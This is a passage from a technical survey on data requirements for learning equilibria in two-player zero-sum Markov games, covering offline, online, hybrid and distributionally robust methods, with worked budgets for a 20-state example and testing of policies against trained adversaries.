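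Nika and colleagues, whose lower bound the previous section described, study games with linear features. They modify the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, which resembles PNVI but bases its penalty on feature vectors instead of counts, to make its estimates resistant to altered records. The error of the modified versions stays close to the unavoidable level as the fraction of altered records varies. The learner needs some idea of how large that fraction might be, and may not be able to determine it from the dataset.

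### Dropping the penalty

Even when the data are uncorrupted, pessimism adds to the error bound, because subtracting a penalty shifts each estimate by an amount proportional to 1/√n and the proof counts that shift as error. Two papers from 2026 omit the penalty and instead use KL regularisation of strength τ towards fixed reference policies, as in the section on self-play.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study one-step games. Their learner fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the regularised game with the fitted payoffs, without subtracting penalties. They prove that its error shrinks as 1/n under unilateral coverage. An earlier method by Ye and colleagues (2024), which subtracted penalties in the same kind of game, had an error that shrank as 1/√n.

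As in self-play, the loss grows with the square of the estimation error, here because a player's loss in the regularised game is exactly τ times the KL divergence between their policy and the best response. If the two policies differ because of errors of size e in the estimated payoffs, the divergence is at most (e/τ)²/2, so the loss is at most e²/(2τ). With τ = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.01. Most of the proof shows that only errors on unilateral deviations affect the loss.

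*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* extends the idea to several steps. Its algorithm ROSE works backwards like PNVI, but without penalties, and finds the regularised equilibrium at each state. A second algorithm, SOS-MD, replaces that exact solution with T rounds of self-play inside the estimated game, which use computing time but no new data. In each round, both players shift probability towards actions that do well against the other's current policy and back towards their reference policies. Thanks to the regularisation, the last policy converges, unlike in simple self-play. The bound on ROSE's error, up to logarithms, is:

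error ≤ (H⁵/τ + H⁹/τ³)·C_uni/n

C_uni is a counterpart of C* for learning with a set of candidate value functions. Using SOS-MD adds an error of about H⁴/(τ√T).

This theorem has a condition that undermines it. Let α be the smallest positive probability that either reference policy gives to any action. After rearranging, the condition is:

1/τ + ln(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²)

The right-hand side is at most 0.25. If a reference policy ever randomises, its α is at most 1/2, so ln(1/α) is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the policy cannot satisfy the condition. Reference policies that never randomise can satisfy it, but then any other action carries an infinite penalty, so the learned policies are simply the reference policies, which can be found without data.

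Even without the term in α, the condition would require τ to be at least 4H², or 400 for H = 10. The total reward in that game is at most 10, so learning could change the odds between two actions by only about 2.5%. The theorem as stated therefore does not establish the fast rate for any multi-step problem in which learning could change the policy substantially, although a better proof might.

Both papers also measure the error as a duality gap in the regularised game, not the original one. To guarantee a gap of ε in the original game with uniform reference policies, τ must be about ε/H, as in the section on self-play. Even if a future proof removed the condition and kept the bound, the bound's first term would require about H⁶/ε² episodes at this τ, which is the usual rate, and its second term would require about H¹²/ε⁴. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, these are 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ episodes, before multiplying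 by C_uni.

The missing penalty matters most when the data lack some pair of actions. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* argues that the reference policy provides implicit pessimism, because actions that it rarely plays get little probability however good they look. But each player has a separate reference policy, and the data may lack a pair of actions even if each policy plays its own action in that pair often. In the small game without (a2, b1), suppose both reference policies play each action half the time and τ = 0.1. Any value for the missing pair fits the data equally well under least squares. If the fitted value is 1, the regularised equilibrium plays a2 about 95% of the time. In game 1 that policy has an exploitability of 0.24, close to the worst possible, while PNVI returns a1 from the same records and has an exploitability of zero.

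## Working out how much data is needed

The bounds for exploration and for fixed datasets use different units and describe slightly different games, so a planner has to convert them before comparing them. The example game has 20 states (S = 20), three actions per player (A = B = 3) and 10 steps per episode (H = 10). The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total for an episode is between 0 and 10. The target error is ε = 1, a tenth of that range. The figures omit constants and, unless noted, logarithms.

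### Converting the units

One episode contains H transitions. Liu and colleagues and Cui and Du count episodes, while Yan and colleagues count single transitions. The online lower bound, H³S(A+B)/ε², is 120,000 episodes, or 1.2 million transitions. Chen and colleagues give a lower bound of H⁴S·max(A, B)/ε² samples from a simulator. This is 600,000 samples, half the 1.2 million above only because they use max(A, B) instead of A + B.

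The reward scale matters more. Some papers scale rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The same target is then ε = 0.1, and the formula H³SAB/ε² becomes HSAB/ε². With its own ε, each formula gives 180,000 episodes. Putting 0.1 into the first formula would give 18 million, 100 times too many. In an average-reward game, the same target is 0.1 per step, the tolerance used in the earlier UCSG example.

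Transition probabilities in the episodic papers can differ from step to step, so the learner must estimate 10 × 180 = 1,800 sets of them. The game of Yan and colleagues has only 180, so the same amount of data gives about ten times as many records per set. If the real game does not change from step to step, an episodic bound overstates the data needed by about a factor of H.

Their game is also discounted. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10, which matches the scale of the episodic game, but 35% of the discount weight falls on steps after the tenth.

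The papers use ε for different errors. Liu and colleagues bound the duality gap, as do Cui and Du. Yan and colleagues bound each player's exploitability, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires an error of 0.5 per player, which takes four times as much data as an error of 1. Someone who wants only the learner's policy can skip this conversion.

### The budget for an error of 1

The table gives the amount of data needed for the episodic game. The leading term is the part of each bound that grows as 1/ε². The next column gives the burn-in, which is a second term added to the leading one for Nash-VI and a minimum dataset size for Cui and Du.

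| Source of data | Leading term, episodes | Episodes the theorem requires | The same in transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, lower bound | 120,000 | 120,000 | 1.2 million |
| Online, Nash-VI | 180,000 | 3.78 million | 37.8 million |
| Fixed dataset, perfectly even coverage | 180,000 | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| Fixed dataset, C* = 3 | 540,000 | 5.4 million | 54 million |
| Fixed dataset, C* = 100 | 18 million | 180 million | 1.8 billion |

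Nash-VI's leading term is 1.5 times the lower bound, but its burn-in of H³S²AB/ε is 3.6 million episodes, 20 times the leading term. For the fixed datasets, the burn-in is 10 times the leading term. A dataset that just meets this burn-in guarantees an error of about 0.32, so the planner has to collect enough data for a smaller error than the target.

These thresholds probably reflect the current theorems more than the games themselves. Chen and colleagues describe a simpler method for a learner with a simulator, which draws the same number of samples for every combination of step, state and actions, estimates the game from them and solves it. About H³/ε² samples of each combination are enough for any ε up to √H, which is 3.2 here. That is 1,000 samples each, or 1.8 million in total, the number of transitions in 180,000 episodes. A perfectly even dataset of that size also has about 1,000 records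 of each combination, but the theorem assumes independent samples, and recorded episodes are not fully independent. For one player, Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms now reach the best possible rate even with very little data, whether the learner has a simulator, explores or uses a fixed dataset.

VI-LCB-Game has no burn-in. In the discounted game with γ = 0.9, it needs 360,000 transitions if the clipped coefficient is 3 and 12 million if it is 100. The figure for a coefficient of 3 is 1/150 of Cui and Du's 54 million. Of that factor of 150, 10 comes from assuming that transitions do not depend on the step, another 10 from having no burn-in, and only 1.5 from replacing AB with A + B. With 100 actions per player, that last factor would be 50.

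### Which coefficient to expect

C* is always at least the larger of the two players' action counts, so 3 is the smallest possible value in this game, but few games allow a value that low. Suppose that, at some step, an opponent facing the learner's equilibrium policy can steer play to any of the 20 states with certainty. The argument behind the lower limit on C* then applies to all 60 pairs of a state and an opponent action, so C* is at least 60. A value near 3 is plausible only if the players have little influence over which state comes next.

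The clipped coefficient does not have this problem. If the data cover all 180 combinations evenly, each makes up 1/180 of the records. The numerator is capped at 1/120, so the coefficient is at most 1.5, and VI-LCB-Game needs at most 180,000 transitions.

Both coefficients depend on an equilibrium that the planner does not know yet. The smallest share of any combination, d_min, is easier to estimate because it requires only counting. Cui and Du's theorem for full coverage requires H³/(d_min·ε²) episodes. If the rarest combination makes up 1 in 10,000 records at its step, that is 10 million episodes, with a burn-in of 100 million. The planner can calculate these numbers before solving anything, but they can be far higher than necessary because the rarest combination may not matter to any equilibrium.

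### How the budget grows as the error shrinks

All the leading terms are proportional to 1/ε². Once they dominate, which they don't yet at ε = 1, halving the error requires four times as much data, both online and offline.

| Target error | Nash-VI | Even coverage | C* = 3 | C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.78 million | 1.8 million | 5.4 million | 180 million |
| 0.5 | 7.92 million | 1.8 million | 5.4 million | 180 million |
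| 0.1 | 54 million | 18 million | 54 million | 1.8 billion |
| 0.01 | 2.16 billion | 1.8 billion | 5.4 billion | 180 billion |

Reducing the target error from 1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the online budget and leaves the offline budgets unchanged, because the offline burn-in already provides enough data for the smaller error. For fixed datasets, halving the error quadruples the data needed once the error is below about 0.32. Nash-VI's budget comes close to quadrupling only well below 0.05, the error at which its two terms are equal. The KL-regularised methods avoid this 1/ε² growth, but only for an error measured in a modified game.

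Online exploration and fixed datasets differ mainly in coverage. An online learner creates its own coverage, and its data requirement includes the factor SAB because it must visit every combination of state and both players' actions that might matter. A dataset's coverage is already fixed. The rarer a needed combination is in the dataset, the more records the learner needs, because most of them concern other combinations. If the combination is missing, no number of records is enough.

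Learning from a recorded dataset can still need less data than exploring online. For a game of this size, the clipped coefficient in the bound for VI-LCB-Game can be as low as 0.15, which would require only 18,000 transitions. This happens when only a few states matter in the long run and the records concentrate on them. An online learner does not know in advance which states those are. The comparison somewhat favors the dataset, though, because the online bound covers every game of this size, while the offline bound covers only games and datasets with a given coefficient.

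### Why these figures are not forecasts

Each theorem guarantees success on the hardest game it covers, so an ordinary game may need far less data. But the theorems' constants and logarithms can make the guaranteed budget much larger than an estimate that omits them. The proofs require only that the constants be large enough, and the logarithms alone can have a large effect. Nash-VI's second term contains the square of ln(SABT/δ), where T is the number of steps played. With δ = 0.05, including this factor raises the budget at ε = 1 from 3.78 million episodes to about 3.8 billion. For VI-LCB-Game at a coefficient of 3, the logarithm raises the budget from 360,000 transitions to about 6.7 million, or about 19 times as many.

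So ratios within one theorem are more reliable than ratios between theorems. Raising the coefficient from 3 to 100 multiplies the requirement by 33 whatever the constant is. The table's suggestion that a dataset with even coverage needs half as many episodes as Nash-VI could easily be wrong in practice.

A pilot run gives a better estimate than any of the formulas. After each episode, Nash-VI can compute the difference between its upper and lower values, which bounds the duality gap. If the difference is 3 after 50,000 episodes and is shrinking in proportion to 1/√K, reaching 1 would take nine times as many episodes, or 450,000. The learner can stop there even if the formulas give a number thousands of times larger.

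The same idea works for a fixed dataset. The planner computes the certificate from the upper and lower versions of the game, first on a quarter of the records and then on all of them. If the data cover the pairs the equilibrium requires, the certificate should roughly halve. In the small game from the first section, with (a2, b2) missing, it falls from 0.272 with 100 records of each other pair to 0.136 with 400. If the missing pair is instead (a2, b1), which the equilibrium requires, it falls only from 0.772 to 0.636 and can never go below 0.5. When the certificate levels off like this, more records from the same source will not help, and someone has to play the missing pair.

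### Starting from a dataset and then exploring

Hybrid reinforcement learning combines recorded and new play, and its theory is mostly about one player. *Policy Finetuning* (2021) studies a learner that has a reference policy close to the best one. Its simplest method plays the reference policy and learns from the results as a fixed dataset. This takes about H³SC*/ε² episodes, where C* measures how well the reference policy covers the best policy. With 20 states, three actions and the same horizon and target, that is 20,000 × C* episodes, while exploring from nothing takes about 60,000. The reference policy therefore saves data only if C* is below 3, the number of actions. When the reference policy covers the best policy only up to a certain step of the episode, a method that combines the two approaches needs less data than either.

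Li, Zhan and colleagues designed a three-stage method that also needs less data than learning only from exploration or only from a fixed dataset. It explores without using reward information, much as VI-Zero does in games, and then uses methods from offline learning. Their measure of coverage allows the dataset to miss part of what the target policy does, and the learner can cover that part by exploring.

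A simpler approach is to load the records into an ordinary optimistic algorithm before the first episode. Combinations with many records then have narrow intervals, and optimism leads the learner to try the others. *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (2024) analyses this by splitting the learner's regret into one part for well-covered combinations and one for the rest. In one experiment, the learner decides each year whether to cut a forest or let it grow. When the records came from a poor policy, the learner spent more of its time on the poorly covered combinations than one that started without records. It also needed fewer online episodes to reach good coverage.

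How much exploration a learner still needs depends on whether it must also prove that its policy is good. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that data covering the best policy are not enough to prove this. Its sufficient condition for skipping exploration entirely is, in essence, that the data cover every policy.

Recording play from a good reference pair of policies isn't enough, because the records don't show what happens when a player deviates. The closest result for zero-sum Markov games is in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, which studies a learner that never sees rewards and imitates players who follow an equilibrium. With a fixed dataset of their play, any method needs at least about C_max/ε² samples. C_max measures coverage of the states that a best response to any policy could reach, including those reached by moves that would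 be foolish against a good player.

The proof uses a game with three states. In the first state, the opponent chooses which of the other two comes next. In equilibrium it never chooses the third state, where the learner could win, so the data do not show how to play there. An opponent that goes there anyway can exploit the learner, although the same move would lose against the equilibrium policy.

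If the learner can instead ask the equilibrium players what they would do, the coverage factor disappears. The paper's algorithm, MAIL-WARM, works as follows:

1. It keeps one player on the equilibrium policy and trains the other to reach each state at each step as often as possible, ignoring rewards.
2. It plays a random mixture of the trained policies against the equilibrium player and records the equilibrium player's actions.
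3. It swaps the roles, repeats both steps and fits a policy for each player to the recorded actions.

The mixture covers every state that the trained player can reach reasonably often, with a ratio of at most 2SAH, which is 1,200 in the worked game. In a 3 × 3 grid game with 72 states, copying a fixed dataset left a gap that more data did not close, while the gap for MAIL-WARM kept shrinking.

MAIL-WARM's guarantee requires about H⁶S³A³/ε² recorded episodes in step 2, where A is the larger of the two players' action counts. In the worked game this is about 2 × 10¹¹, and the training in step 1 needs even more. By the same kind of count, Nash-VI needs 3.78 million. Unlike Nash-VI, MAIL-WARM does not need to see rewards, but it assumes that someone who already plays an equilibrium is available to answer questions.

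For an ordinary zero-sum Markov game with observed rewards, there seems to be no published bound for a learner that starts from a dataset and then explores. An obvious approach is to load the dataset into Nash-VI's counts, which could reduce the number of new rounds needed. In the small game, the self-play learner started from 400 records of each pair except (a2, b1) and needed only 19 new rounds to settle on a1.

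A similar saving in longer games is plausible but unproven. Suppose the records cover 15 of the 20 states in the worked game, with 1,000 records of each combination at each step. If the data requirement splits between covered and uncovered combinations as it does for one player, exploration has to cover the other five states, which takes 5 × 9 × 1,000 = 45,000 episodes, a quarter of Nash-VI's leading term. Nobody has shown that the burn-in would shrink in the same proportion.

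Merging old and new counts also makes sense only if both come from the same game. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) points out that most hybrid methods assume this, although many real environments change over time. If the transition probabilities have changed since the data was recorded, the intervals around the merged averages can be narrow but exclude the true values, and an optimistic learner may then not revisit the combinations where the old data is misleading.

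## When the environment may differ from the one that gave the data

All the methods so far assume that the learner will play in the same environment that produced its data. But a simulator may get some transition probabilities wrong, and a real environment may have changed since the data were recorded. The learner then has to guard against this difference as well as the opponent. The opponent's actions appear in the data, so the learner can estimate what follows each of them. But no amount of data from the original environment shows how the transition probabilities will differ, so the learner has to decide in advance how large a difference to guard against.

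### A game with a range of environments

A distributionally robust Markov game has an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition probabilities the learner wants to guard against. The set is centred on the training environment, which generates the data. In the most common version, for each step, state and pair of actions, it contains every distribution over next states within a total-variation distance σ of the training one. This distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, so with σ = 0.1, up to a tenth of the probability can move to different next states.

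A policy's worst-case value is now its lowest expected reward over all opponent policies and all environments P in the set:

worst-case value of μ at range σ = min over ν and P of V_P(μ, ν)

The highest such value, V*_σ, replaces the game value. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a learner who knows the training probabilities can adapt Shapley's method by replacing the average value of the next state with the lowest average in the uncertainty set, then solving each table as before. To find the lowest average, the learner moves up to σ of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable state in the game.

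Suppose the opponent has no influence, a safe action always leads to a state worth 0.6, and a gamble leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Moving probability σ from each action's best outcome to the worthless state lowers the gamble's value by σ but the safe action's by only 0.6σ.

| σ | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
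| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.3 |

The gamble is better in the training environment, but the safe action is the robust choice once σ exceeds 0.25.

Treating the environment as part of the opponent changes the problem, as Lu, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024; the 2026 revision covers two-player games). The environment's response can depend on both actions, but the opponent must choose without seeing the learner's action. In the matching game from the first section, suppose each reward is the probability of reaching a state worth 1, and σ = 0.2. A match is then worth 0.8, and choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees the learner 0.4. An opponent who saw the learner's action would always avoid a match, and the learner would get 0.

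The definition also has to specify whose worst case counts. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, use a single payoff that both the opponent and the environment minimise. Other papers let each player plan for the environment that is worst for that player. Zhou and Wei point out that the two players' worst-case payoffs then generally don't sum to zero. An equilibrium of the resulting game need not give the learner the best guarantee against the opponent and the environment together, so a learner who wants that guarantee needs the single payoff.

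### Why exploration can fail

Lu and colleagues prove that exploring the training environment may never produce the data the learner needs. Their example has one player, two states and three steps. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. Play starts in the good state and never leaves it in the training environment. From the bad state, one action returns to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The example has two versions that differ only in which action is better.

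Both versions produce the same data, because the learner never sees the bad state. But the uncertainty set includes an environment that moves play there with probability σ after the first step, and the learner must then guess how to play. A wrong guess lowers the worst-case value by σ(p − q). However the learner guesses, its losses in the two versions add up to this amount, so in at least one version it loses at least half of it per episode. Its regret over K episodes therefore grows in proportion to σK. With σ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the loss is at least 0.04 per episode, or 400 over 10,000 episodes. This loss doesn't show up in training, where the learner collects the full reward of 3 in every episode.

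In a longer version of the example, the regret is proportional to σHK. The bad state need not be completely unreachable. If the training environment led there with probability 2^(−H), the learner would need a number of episodes exponential in H to see it.

*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) proves the same σHK bound for two-player games in which the players' rewards need not be opposed. These games include zero-sum games, which in turn include one-player problems.

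Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, argue that regret can be at least proportional to σK·min(H, AB), but their example doesn't establish that regret must grow with AB. In the example, the players share the same reward and can leave the bad state only by playing one secret pair of actions. Regret is measured by how much a player could gain by changing policy alone. If both players choose wrongly, neither can escape alone, so that regret is zero.

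### Assumptions that restore learning

A formula that Lu and colleagues prove for the lowest average shows exactly what the training data lack. Let V be the value of the next state and V_min the lowest value of any state, and write (x)⁺ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then:

lowest average = max over η of { η − E[(η − V)⁺] − σ(η − V_min)⁺ }

Here E is the average in the training environment, which the learner can estimate by playing. Only V_min can depend on a state the learner has never visited.

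Lu and colleagues therefore assume that V_min is zero, so the learner does not have to estimate it. In the example above, the maximum for the gamble at σ = 0.1 is at η = 1, which gives 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, as in the table. A fail state, which pays nothing and which play never leaves, is enough to make V_min zero. In a model of stock control, for example, Lu and colleagues use a fail state for a backlog of orders larger than the model tracks.

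Zheng and Lin argue that the assumption is mild because anyone can add an isolated fail state to a game without changing its value in the training environment, but the added state does change the robust problem. In the two-state example with σ = 0.1, the best policy's worst-case value falls from 2.79 to 2.71 because the worst environment now sends play to the fail state instead of the bad state.

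The learner can guarantee 2.71 in the original problem too, because rewards are never negative and so the real bad state is at least as good as the fail state. But it still does not know what to do in the bad state, and the added fail state only removes that choice from the calculation. The assumption therefore suits games in which leaving the normal range of play is a total loss. Where recovery is possible, the guarantee still holds, but the learner may miss the best policy.

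Measuring the change by KL divergence also avoids the problem, because the divergence is infinite if the new environment adds a next state that the training environment never produces. The robustness guarantee therefore covers only changes in the probabilities of transitions that are possible in the training environment.

### Exploring when the worst state is worthless

MORNAVI, the algorithm of Farhat and colleagues, works much like Nash-VI but plans for the worst environment in the uncertainty set. Where Nash-VI averages the values of next states, MORNAVI takes the lowest such average among the environments within σ of the estimated one, separately for each player. The players still play only in the training environment.

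With fail states and total-variation distance, the regret over K episodes of a two-player game is at most about √(min{1/σ, H}·H²SAB·K), so about min{1/σ, H}·H²SAB/ε² episodes are enough for an error of ε. For the 20-state game of the budget section, with H = 10, three actions per player and ε = 1, this comes to 180,000 episodes at σ = 0, 90,000 at σ = 0.2 and 36,000 at σ = 0.5. The σ = 0 figure is the same as Nash-VI's leading term.

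Guarding against a larger change takes less data because future rewards matter less. If play can fall into a worthless state with probability σ at every step, the worst-case total reward over H steps is at most 1 + (1 − σ) + (1 − σ)² and so on, which is below 1/σ. But an error of a given size is then a larger share of the total. At σ = 0.5 the total is at most about 2 instead of 10, so an error of 1 is about half of the most the learner could guarantee.

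One term in the theorem's printed margin shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, while the proof uses 1/n. The printed margin would multiply the regret by about H^(3/2)S, or 630 in this game. The theorem applies to the version in which each player has its own worst environment, and it requires fail states for both players. In a zero-sum game, that means one permanent state in which the learner gets nothing and another in which the opponent gets nothing. The approach of Lu and colleagues needs only the learner's fail state.

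With KL divergence, MORNAVI needs no fail state, but its regret bound contains a factor of e^(H²), which is about 10⁴³ for H = 10. Farhat and colleagues say that the probability of the rarest possible transition can replace this factor, so the bound is useful only if no transition is extremely rare.

One test of MORNAVI uses a game with four states and two steps in which both players get the same reward. A risky pair of actions leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a trap worth 0. A safer pair leads to the state worth 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a state worth 0.6. In the training environment, the risky pair is worth 0.90 and the safer one 0.84. With a KL radius of 0.25, the worst-case value is about 0.64 for the risky pair and 0.70 for the safer one, so the safer pair becomes the better choice.

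In the experiment, MORNAVI did worse than an ordinary version of Nash-VI when the environment stayed nearly the same, as expected for a method that guards against change, and better when the environment changed more. The same pattern appeared in a variant where the players had different rewards, but neither game was zero-sum.

Two papers extend the online approach to games too large for a table of states. One, by Zheng and Lin, assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, and that the uncertainty set changes each feature's transition distribution separately. If the features meet certain conditions and every player's lowest value is zero, their algorithm DR-CCE-LSI has regret of about dH·min{H, 1/σ}·√K, where σ is the smallest range among the players.

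Zhou and Wei start from a general set of candidate value functions. Their method, ODRB, has four parts:

1. It fits the lowest average from training data, using a formula of the same kind as the one above.
2. It keeps that fit fixed and tests the candidates on fresh data, rejecting those that are inconsistent with it.
3. Among the remaining candidates, it plans with the one that gives the highest value at the starting state.
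4. It sometimes has one player deviate from the planned pair of policies, to collect data on replies that the pair would not produce.

Zhou and Wei's general guarantees depend on several assumptions, including that the training data cover the situations that matter in the worst environment. They give fully specified results for the tabular case and for linear features. To compute regret, they subtract the worst-environment value of each policy pair played from V*_σ and sum the differences. Like low regret against the opponent, a low total does not certify an approximate equilibrium, as they acknowledge.

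### An opponent the learner does not control

Lu and colleagues study a learner who faces a live opponent while training and wants protection from a changed environment later. The opponent may choose a new policy before each episode in response to everything that has happened. The learner sees the opponent's actions, and all the data come from the training environment. If V_σ(μ, ν) is the lowest expected reward of a pair of policies over the uncertainty set, the regret is:

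sum over k of V*_σ − V_σ(μ_k, ν_k)

This definition uses the policy the opponent actually played but assumes the worst-case environment. The learner cannot calculate its regret from the rewards it received, because those came from the milder training environment.

At each state, the OPROVI-TV-MG algorithm solves a table of optimistic worst-environment values and plays its own side of the solution. If the lowest value is zero for every pair of policies, its regret is at most about min{H, 1/σ}·HS√(ABK). In the 20-state game with σ = 0.2, reaching an average regret of 1 takes about 9 million episodes, 100 times MORNAVI's 90,000. Nash-VI and MORNAVI get tighter margins from the difference between their upper and lower estimates. Lu and colleagues use a wider margin because the lower estimate would be based on an opponent policy that the real opponent may not play.

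Low total regret against a live opponent doesn't make a policy robust, even when the regret accounts for changes in the environment. Planning for a worse environment doesn't provide data on actions the opponent never plays. A learner therefore has to control both players to find the opponent's strongest replies, and has to reach the states that a changed environment could lead to.

### What a fixed dataset has to contain

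*Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents RTZ-VI-LCB, an offline algorithm that adds the uncertainty set to a method like VI-LCB-Game. It splits the dataset in half, uses one half to decide how many records of each state to keep, and draws those records from the other half, so that the proof can treat the kept records as independent. As in VI-LCB-Game, each player's policy comes from its own table with a variance-based penalty, but the tables now use averages under the worst environment in the uncertainty set.

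The printed algorithm can return the wrong policy for the learner. The table that determines this policy correctly subtracts the penalty, but it uses the highest average over the uncertainty set, which is the worst case for the opponent rather than the learner. In the example of the safe action and the gamble, with σ = 0.4, the highest average is 0.76 for the safe action and 1 for the gamble. With plenty of data, the algorithm would therefore return the gamble, although its worst-case value is 0.3, lower than the safe action's 0.36.

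The paper's measure of error has the same feature, so the theorem is consistent with the algorithm but bounds the wrong quantity for this purpose. The natural correction is to use the lowest average in the learner's table, as the rest of this field does. The same rates seem plausible for that version, but the published theorem doesn't cover it.

The coverage condition is the more important part of the paper for comparing sources of data. It extends ordinary unilateral coverage by requiring the data to cover everything that a deviation by either player can reach in any environment in the uncertainty set. The coefficient C_r compares how often each combination occurs in the worst such environment with how often it occurs in the dataset. Like the clipped coefficient, it caps the numerator at 1/(S(A + B)).

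This addition is demanding for total-variation sets. An environment within distance σ can send play to any state with probability at least σ, so the dataset needs some records of every state at every step after the first. Li and colleagues give 1/(S(A + B)) as the smallest possible C_r, but C_r cannot be that low here once σ is moderately large. In the 20-state game with σ = 0.2, each state has at least five necessary action pairs that reach the cap of 1/120, so C_r is at least 100/120 ≈ 0.83, while the ordinary clipped coefficient could be as low as 0.15. A dataset concentrated on a few states therefore loses most of its advantage when the environment may change.

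The number of transitions the algorithm needs is about:

C_r·H⁴S(A + B)·f/ε²

f = min{ (Hσ − 1 + (1 − σ)^H)/σ², H }

When both players have the same σ, the factor f, which is meant to show how the uncertainty range affects the data requirement, equals H for almost every σ. With H = 10, f falls below 10 only when σ is above about 0.89, and it is still 9 at σ = 1.

The paper's lower bound does depend on σ, at about C_r·H³S(A + B)·min{1/σ, H}/ε². The upper bound matches it in S, A + B and ε, but is larger by a factor of H when σ ≤ 1/H and by a factor of H²σ when σ > 1/H. The upper bound also holds only above a minimum dataset size, which grows as the rarest recorded combination becomes rarer. The earlier offline result in *Double Pessimism* needs about C·H⁵S²AB/ε² transitions, where C is that paper's unclipped coefficient, so the new upper bound improves the dependence on states and actions.

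Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated games with 50 states, two actions per player and 100 steps, and averaged the results over 100 runs. At every sample size, it did better than the same method without a penalty. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell with sample size at a slope of −0.488, close to the −0.5 that the theory predicts. But random games don't test the hard case, where the changed environment leads to states that the dataset barely covers.

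### Where a dataset can do what exploration cannot

Laixi Shi and colleagues published the simulator algorithm DR-NVI in 2024. It solves the robust game from samples of every combination of step, state and actions, so the learner never has to reach a state by playing, and it needs no fail state. According to the comparison by Farhat and colleagues, DR-NVI needs about H³SAB·min{1/σ, H}/ε² samples, and any simulator method needs at least about H³S·max{A, B}·min{1/σ, H}/ε².

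The table shows the requirements for the 20-state game at σ = 0.2 and ε = 1, without constants and logarithms. The dataset covers all combinations evenly, so C_r = 1.5.

| Source of data | Transitions | What the theorem assumes about unreached states |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, DR-NVI | 900,000 | nothing, since the learner can query them |
| Exploration, MORNAVI | 900,000 | the worst state is worthless |
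| Fixed dataset, RTZ-VI-LCB | 18 million, after a minimum of 21.6 million | the records include them |

When the worst state has value zero, exploration needs no more data than a simulator. The dataset's figure is larger mostly because its upper bound is loose, since the lower bound for the same dataset is also 900,000. The assumption in the last column matters more than these numbers, because without it exploration fails however much data it collects.

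A dataset can include states that the training environment never reaches from the usual start, because some of the recorded episodes may have started elsewhere. The analysis of Li and colleagues allows the starting states in the data to have a different distribution from those in the game the learner will play. In the two-state example, suppose 1% of the records at the second step come from the bad state, split evenly between its two actions. The worst environment at σ = 0.1 leads there 10% of the time, so the coverage ratio for each action is 0.1/0.005 = 20, which is high but finite. Among 10,000 episodes, about 50 would show each action, easily enough to tell a 90% chance of returning from a 10% chance. A learner who explores from the good state would have no such records even after 10 million episodes.

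Most datasets don't have this advantage. If all the recorded episodes began in the good state, C_r is infinite and the dataset is no better than exploration. Before collecting more data, it therefore helps to list the states that a changed environment could lead to and check whether any recorded episodes start there. If none do, a few episodes that start in those states can be more useful than millions from the usual start.

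## Testing the policy against trained adversaries

Every certificate so far has relied on counts or on known features. The joint angles and speeds of a simulated walking robot never repeat exactly, so counting visits to each state doesn't help, and researchers usually judge the robot's policy by experiment. They freeze the policy, train an adversary against it and measure how much reward the policy still earns. Because the policy is frozen, the adversary has a one-player problem, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it.

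### What the test proves

The trained adversary is only one of the policies an opponent could use. The worst-case value is the minimum over all of them, so the learner's expected reward against this adversary can only be equal to it or higher. The test therefore gives an upper estimate, which is loose if training stopped early or missed a weakness. The pessimistic values in earlier sections err in the other direction, so the two form a bracket:

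pessimistic value ≤ worst-case value ≤ expected reward against the trained adversary

In the small game, the learner with 400 records of every pair except (a2, b1) could certify that a1 earns at least 0.182. If an adversary trained against a1 learns to play b1, and a1 averages 0.25 over 1,000 test rounds, Hoeffding's inequality puts the expected reward within 0.043 of that average. Combined with the certified lower bound, this places a1's worst-case value between 0.182 and 0.293. If the adversary were still playing b2 after training, the average would be 0.5 and the upper end 0.543, giving a correct but much wider range.

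A test of this kind can show that a policy is not robust, but not that it is. If a policy always plays a2, an adversary that plays b1 brings its average to 0, so its worst-case value is at most 0.043. Since a1 guarantees 0.182, the game value is at least 0.182, and always playing a2 falls short of it by at least 0.139. Comparing two policies by their test scores is less reliable, because the policy with the higher score may be more robust or may have faced a badly trained adversary.

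Finding a strong attack can take little training. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe earlier experiments in which adversaries defeated leading self-play agents after training for less than 3% as many steps as those agents had. A good record against training partners is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Training against an adversary

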